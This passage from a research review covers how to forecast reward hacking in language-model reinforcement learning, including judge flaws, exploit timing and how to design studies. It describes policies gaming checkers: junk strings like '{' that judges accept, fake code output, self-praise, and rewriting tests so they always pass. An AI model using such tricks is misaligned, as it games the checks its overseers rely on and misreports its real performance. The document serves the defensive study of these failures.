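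Ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, roughly as much as three runs of the 4B model. The researchers could then simulate further training recipes with almost no extra compute. They used these simulations to choose four problem orderings, which they tested in real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. It began earlier when easy problems came first than with many of the alternatives. The researchers attribute this to hard problems coming together late in training, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. This is consistent with the effect of difficulty that Lyu and colleagues found.

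### Why the two forecasts need different evidence

Lyu and colleagues could rank flaws from measurements of the starting policy and the judge, while in *SimHack* the initial hacking rate was a poor guide to when hacking began. These results can both hold because competing flaws in one run share the same learning rate, problems and number of outputs. Changing one of these settings to speed up exploitation of one flaw will often speed up exploitation of the others too, leaving their order unchanged. When the training recipe changes and the loophole stays the same, those settings determine the difference in onset.

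Both studies needed earlier training runs to forecast timing. Lyu and colleagues fitted their equation to 12 cases of exploitation, all with the same training settings, so a different learning rate or batch size would probably require a new fit. The simulator can allow for such changes, but it must first learn from reference runs in which hacking took place, and the target runs must use problems from the same pool.

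How far a trick spreads may also depend on the model family. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. Its *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that Qwen3 models tend not to carry hacking from one programming problem to another, and reports that the GPT-OSS family carried it over much more readily after supervised fine-tuning. The simulator's reference and target models were both Qwen3, so its success doesn't show that links learned from one family would apply to another.

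Measuring a rare propensity is also hard. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* started a model's reasoning with words that tended to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. Early in fine-tuning, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, and the method missed these. The trend in the estimates did predict which kinds of exploit would become common, but mostly by separating a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

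Measurements taken during training can also help predict hacking. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on flawed tests and repeatedly asked them whether a program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how someone could exploit the gap. The models got better at answering these questions before they hacked often, and their scores predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. This method needs checkpoints from the run itself, so it can't help a developer choose a judge or training recipe beforehand.

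The biggest limitation of the forecasts made before training is that they cover only known flaws. Lyu and colleagues used one 1.5B policy, problems with whole-number answers, and published kinds of junk that they had taught the policy to produce. The simulator depends on a detector that recognizes each hack. A larger policy might find a trick that neither method covers.

Newer judges may also have fewer of the listed flaws. Qwen3.6-35B, the largest judge in the exposure study, accepted "{" on 85% of problems but almost none of the other strings. The newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and no other string on more than 0.4%, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it. A list of junk answers would not have included the invented usage policies that fooled Liu and colleagues' judges, and nobody has yet tested whether exposure can predict such elaborate tricks.

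## Designing a prompted study that anticipates training

Lyu and colleagues forecast failures from a few specific measurements, as did the *SimHack* researchers. A developer with a starting policy and several candidate judges could combine those measurements with the methods from the debate and reward-model experiments. Most of the resulting plan needs no training, but it ends with a small training run because no prompted measurement has yet proved reliable enough to replace one.

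### Report the judge's errors by type

A judge's overall accuracy is most informative when its errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, so a policy can learn to trigger it.

Training tolerates a lot of random error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* describes experiments in which Qwen3 8B learned to write Python programs while the researchers corrupted the test results. Sometimes they reversed every result for a group of programs. When they did this up to 20% of the time, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with clean tests, although the confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

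Reversing all the rewards in a GRPO group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, an output with advantage *A* has an average advantage of

(1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

At 20%, the average advantage is still 60% of its normal size and has the right sign.

The researchers redrew these errors each time, so the policy had no fixed weakness to exploit. They also tried two language models as judges, with one run each. With a 30B judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean tests. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores rose.

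In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", progress stalled. When it instead accepted any answer containing "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The initial false-positive rate did not predict how bad the damage would be. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low stalled progress. A checker that accepted errors in only one direction let through fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results. Wrongful rejections did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

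A prompted study should therefore list the false-positive rate for each type of wrong output alongside the judge's overall accuracy.

### Search for flaws that nobody has listed

Published families of junk answers are a good start, but a new judge may have other weaknesses. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray runs a loose and a strict version of a checker on the same inputs, then inspects the cases that only the loose one accepts.

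Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 17%. Of the 60, it accepted every one in which the right number appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer, and no others. A developer who doesn't require a marked answer might not consider this a flaw. Another checker accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so its false-positive rate of zero doesn't show that it can detect faults.

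Fuzzing mostly produces variations on flaws that someone has already imagined, but prompt optimization may find others. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used GEPA, which involves two language models. One attempts tasks under a system prompt. The other reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the prompt to increase the reward.

In one of their three environments, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, and GEPA's prompts stated this strategy plainly. Across the environments, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning did. Before converging, reinforcement learning also called the model being optimized roughly 20 to 160 times as often as GEPA did.

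This makes prompt optimization a way to extend the list of flaws that takes little compute, but it gives weaker evidence about which flaws training will find. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model could carry out without reasoning, and most of their GEPA runs told the second model to look for hacks. That model was also a frontier system, so it might think of tricks that a 30B policy would rarely try.

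In-context reinforcement learning, which shows a model its earlier attempts with their rewards, looks less useful. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that models improved almost as much when the rewards were reversed, random or missing. With the earlier attempts held fixed, only 14 of 360 combinations of task and model did better with true rewards than with either reversed or random ones. The models were mostly imitating the attempts in the prompt. A model in this kind of test might therefore improve about as much with a flawed judge as with a good one, even though training against the two judges would give different results.

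### Measure how often the policy produces each flaw

The false-positive rates have to be combined with propensities, because a policy is unlikely to learn a trick it almost never tries. If a type of output has propensity *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, the number of samples needed is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

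Seeing a behaviour with a propensity of 0.1% at least once, with 95% probability, requires about 3,000 samples. One sighting gives only a rough idea of the rate, though, and a 95% chance of at least ten sightings requires about 15,700. The samples should also cover many prompts, since a flaw may appear on only a few of them.

If a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of a model's outputs, a prompted study with even 3,000 samples would miss it about 74% of the time. But the behaviour would appear about eight times in a training run of 300 steps with 256 outputs each.

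In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to extrapolate. For each query, they measured the probability of a particular bad output, even if the model never produced it. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Then −ln *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law in *n*, so it shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

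The first two rows below are invented measurements, and the last two follow from the power law.

| Queries | Probability of the bad output on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value. The model stayed the same, so the method can estimate a rare propensity at the start of training but not how training will change it. Each forecast also depends on the ten highest probabilities in the sample, which makes it sensitive to chance.

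EleutherAI's method of starting a model's reasoning with words that encourage an exploit is not a reliable shortcut for estimating exploit rates. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings led to an exploit about 4% of the time, but the model had about a 1 in 7 million chance of writing a typical opening itself. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimated exploit rate of about 6 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000.

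The trend in the estimates was more informative, but all the training was supervised fine-tuning. Until someone tests the method on reinforcement learning runs, directly counting a large sample is safer.

### Check whether each flaw accompanies good answers

A flaw can spread partly because it tends to appear in answers that deserve a reward anyway. Egashira and colleagues measured this tendency by averaging the advantage that a perfect checker would have given outputs containing a particular phrase. They estimated this average from 9,216 outputs of the untrained model, then trained with checkers that accepted any output containing the phrase.

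| | Phrase appears mostly in better answers | Phrase appears mostly in worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | Phrase can spread, and accuracy stalls | Phrase usually fades |

These are tendencies, and the last cell is not guaranteed to be safe. Lyu and colleagues studied junk answers that were always wrong, yet some spread on hard problems after the researchers raised the answers' propensities to a few percent or less.

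*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in open-ended tasks. (This is not the Wang group that trained small policies on school mathematics.) The researchers added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an output had a chosen feature, such as a particular word or self-praise. A 4B policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, and the hacking began between steps 68 and 478.

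Wang and colleagues compared these times with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a successful output divided by the odds in an unsuccessful one. If self-praise appears in 4% of successful outputs and 2% of unsuccessful ones, the ratio is (0.04/0.96)/(0.02/0.98), or about 2. Hacking tended to begin earlier when the ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across the six runs. They calculated the ratio from the first 60 training steps, but a prompted study could calculate it from the starting policy's outputs.

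They also asked the untrained model to produce each feature. It succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them, but only 66% of the time for a strict format. In the one run where the policy exploited the format bonus, that hack spread more slowly than the others once it had begun. Such a test takes a few hundred outputs per feature and could show which flaws would be hard for the policy to exploit.

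### Choose hard prompts and optimize each player separately

The prompts should include problems that the policy usually fails, since Lyu and colleagues saw more exploitation on these. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests. Both models ended up cheating on medium and hard problems. On easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, but Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer of them, still cheated. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models started cheating.

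The next step is to apply selection and plot proposer accuracy against win rate, since win rate can rise through either better answers or better persuasion. If accuracy falls as win rate rises, the judge is already rewarding something other than accuracy under modest selection pressure.

A debate study should increase selection for the proposer and the critic separately, as Arcadia Alignment did with nested best-of-n. If both increase together, a fall in accuracy could come from a proposer that bluffs or a critic that attacks good work, and these problems need different remedies. The judge should also give graded scores. Arcadia Alignment points out that a judge that votes five times would leave many solutions tied at five out of five, with no way to choose between them.

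### Keep the ground truth independent of the judge

The study needs correct labels that neither the training judge nor the policy can influence. Experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that a stronger AI judge is not a safe substitute for such labels, and a panel of judges may not help either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when several judges share a doubt, training can make the policy refuse, and that using a jury of judges does not remove the effect.

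More data from the training run can't replace these labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in its model of training, even the complete record of a run gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the checker accepted. Someone has to establish independently whether at least some of the answers are correct. For mathematics and programming, they can use reference answers or hidden tests. For open-ended work, experts will probably have to check a random sample, with enough time to do it properly.

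Some studies also use detectors that flag suspicious outputs. Including a detector in the reward may train the policy to conceal what the detector is meant to flag, so detectors meant for measurement should stay out of the reward.

### Record predictions and test them with a small run

Researchers should write down their predictions before training, including what would count as a failure. Otherwise, once a run is finished, they can easily find some earlier measurement that seems to match the outcome. They should also record a simpler forecast for comparison, such as "the more accurate judge will train the better policy", to see whether the extra measurements were worth making. The test should include runs that look similar before training but could turn out differently. In EleutherAI's test, eight of the ten cases in which an exploit never became common were easy to predict because they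 came from models that had not trained on exploits.

A training run can also mislead if it is too short. In all five runs with each model, Wu and Tang saw attempts to rewrite the tests fall and then rise. The models tried from the first step, but wrote tests their own programs couldn't pass. They mostly gave up after about 10 steps, then started again after about 25 with tests that always passed. A researcher who stopped at step 20 might have concluded that training was removing the problem. Counting attempts as well as successes would have given some warning.

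Later failures need much longer runs. Of the six cases of hacking that Wang and colleagues produced, only two began within 100 steps.

EleutherAI found that results also depend on the choice of model, so a clean result with one model family is weak evidence about another. If the developer can't train the model it plans to use, it should at least test models from two families.

### When prompting costs more than training

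Depending on its design, a prompted study can cost more than a training run. Arcadia Alignment's full tree, including rebuttals, takes about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 per question. Each question cost about $500, or roughly $14,000 for 28 questions. The MATS researchers' 100-step training run with a 30B model cost about $250.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because one study used a frontier model and the other a much smaller open-weight one. A prompted study can be worth the extra cost when outsiders can't train the model they care about. Most of the expense came from rebuttals. Without them, the tree needs about 2,550 calls, or roughly $25 per question at the same price per call.

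Prompted studies have a clearer advantage when researchers want to compare many judges, because they can reuse the same outputs for each one. Judging one question's tree cost Arcadia Alignment about $3. A training study needs a new run for each judge. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, each run took about 64 hours of H100 GPU time, which limited most settings to a single run.

### A worked example

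Suppose a developer wants to train a 30B open-weight model on mathematics problems with known answers. The developer must choose between two judges and decide whether to add a critic, which gives four conditions. The sample sizes in the plan below are illustrative.

| Stage | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the starting policy | 500 hard problems × 20 solutions = 10,000 outputs | Measure propensities and see which flaws accompany correct answers |
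| Test each judge on known flaws | 12 types × 100 problems × 2 judges = 2,400 verdicts | Measure false-positive rates by type |
| Apply selection | 60 problems × 32 solutions, with 8 critiques of each = 17,280 calls | Plot accuracy against win rate for each player |
| Train | 4 conditions × 2 seeds × 500 steps | Test the predictions |

In the first stage, a behaviour with a propensity of 0.1% should appear about ten times. That is enough to distinguish it from a behaviour ten times more common, but not from one slightly more common. In the second stage, with 100 problems per type, each false-positive rate has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. Before the second stage, the developer could run GEPA against each judge to look for types to add to the list.

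The selection stage needs more questions than Arcadia Alignment used. If the effect of a critic varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 60 questions give a margin of error of about 8 points for the average effect. With 10 questions, the margin would be about 19 points, which could be larger than most of the effects a developer would care about.

The developer would then record predictions such as these:

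1. With judge A, the policy will first exploit answers that claim a result without any working, since this type has the highest exposure.
2. Without a critic, judge A will train a less accurate policy than judge B.
3. Adding a critic will raise final accuracy with judge A but make little difference with judge B.
4. As a rival forecast, judge A will train the better policy because its overall accuracy is higher.

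At Arcadia Alignment's price of about one cent per call, generating the outputs for the prompted stages would cost about $270, plus a few dollars for judging if the judges are as cheap as Arcadia's. At the MATS price of $2.50 per step, the eight training runs would cost $10,000. The prompted study is far cheaper here because it has no rebuttals and the training runs are long enough to catch late failures. A developer with less money could fine-tune the policy to produce the flaws more often, as Lyu and colleagues did, and then use shorter runs. The result would be weaker evidence about when an ordinary policy would find the flaws.

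How the predictions fail can show which stage to improve. If the policy exploits a flaw that was not on the list, the search was too narrow. If it exploits a listed flaw in an unexpected order, the propensities or false-positive rates were probably too uncertain, or the flaw had an advantage that exposure doesn't capture. If accuracy falls in training after rising under selection, the policy may have learned a trick that was too rare to appear among 32 solutions, or one that adds only a little reward on each problem but works on all of them.
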